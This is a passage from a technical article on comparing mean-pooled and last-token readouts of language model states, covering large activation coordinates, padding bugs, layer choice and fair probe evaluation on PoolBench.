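The large coordinate also distorts cosine similarity. Suppose the means of two unrelated texts are perpendicular and have length 20 when the large coordinate is left out. Their similarity should be 0. With the large coordinate included, it is 0.5 if both texts have 20 tokens and about 0.002 if both have 400, so short texts would look alike merely because they are short.

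The size of the problem depends on the layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the large values to one layer, after which residual connections carry them to later layers. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that they emerge after several early layers and shrink near the last one. Mean pooling may therefore work well near the last layer but badly in the middle layers, where researchers often train probes.

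Leaving out the first token removes much of the distortion, but not in a model that also has a very large state at the first full stop. In a one-sentence text, that full stop may be the last token, and the last-token readout would then use the distorted state directly. Scaling every state to length 1 before averaging limits the influence of any one token. In PoolBench, this changed the mean's score only from 0.770 to 0.769, perhaps because most of the texts have similar lengths.

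### Instructions, padding and layers

Text around the input can dominate a mean. If a 30-token instruction comes before a 10-token query, 75% of the states in an average over all positions come from the instruction and are the same for every query. These shared states raise all cosine similarities between queries, although a probe can treat them as a constant if the total length stays the same. Tokens after the input affect the last-token readout instead. In some chat templates, for example, the final state reflects whether the model will refuse.

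Mishandled padding is a common source of errors. To process a batch of texts at once, programs add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. If the padding comes after the text, code that takes the last position reads a padding token for every text except the longest. If code averages over all 100 positions of a 20-token text with 80 padding tokens, four fifths of the states in the mean come from padding. The same text can then get different vectors depending on which other texts are in the batch.

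These errors don't always produce obviously wrong results. A last-token readout that accidentally uses a padding token after the text may still score above chance, because that token can attend to the text unless the program prevents this. A reader would see only a weak last-token baseline.

If a study uses the same layer for both readouts, which one scores higher may depend on the layer. Studies can avoid this by choosing the best layer for each readout on separate validation data. If they instead choose among 32 layers by test score, the highest score will partly reflect luck, especially on a small test set.

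### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same model, the same texts and the same split into training and test data for both readouts. Near-copies of a text, such as PoolBench's rewritten versions, must all be in the training data or all in the test data. Each readout needs its own trained probe. The probes should be of the same type, and the researcher should put equal effort into tuning them and choosing their layers.

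A paper should list the positions it averages over, including any start, instruction, template and end tokens. For the last-token readout, it should name the last token. It should also report any scaling of the states and whether the probe averages states, scores or probabilities. Running one text alone and then in a batch with longer texts is a quick test for padding errors, because the two vectors should agree apart from small rounding differences.

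Other checks can show what a probe has learned. Training a classifier on text length alone shows whether length predicts the label. Adding the same neutral sentence to the end of every test text shows how much each readout depends on the final words. Moving the decisive phrase, as in the bridge sentences, separates the effect of position from the effect of the task.

Both readouts are scored on the same test texts, so a margin of error for the difference between their scores is more informative than a separate margin for each. Repeated training runs show how much of the difference is due to chance in training. Results for each task belong next to the average because the average can hide large gaps. In PoolBench's results for Llama, the two readouts differ by only 0.01 on average but by 0.28 on conditional sentences.
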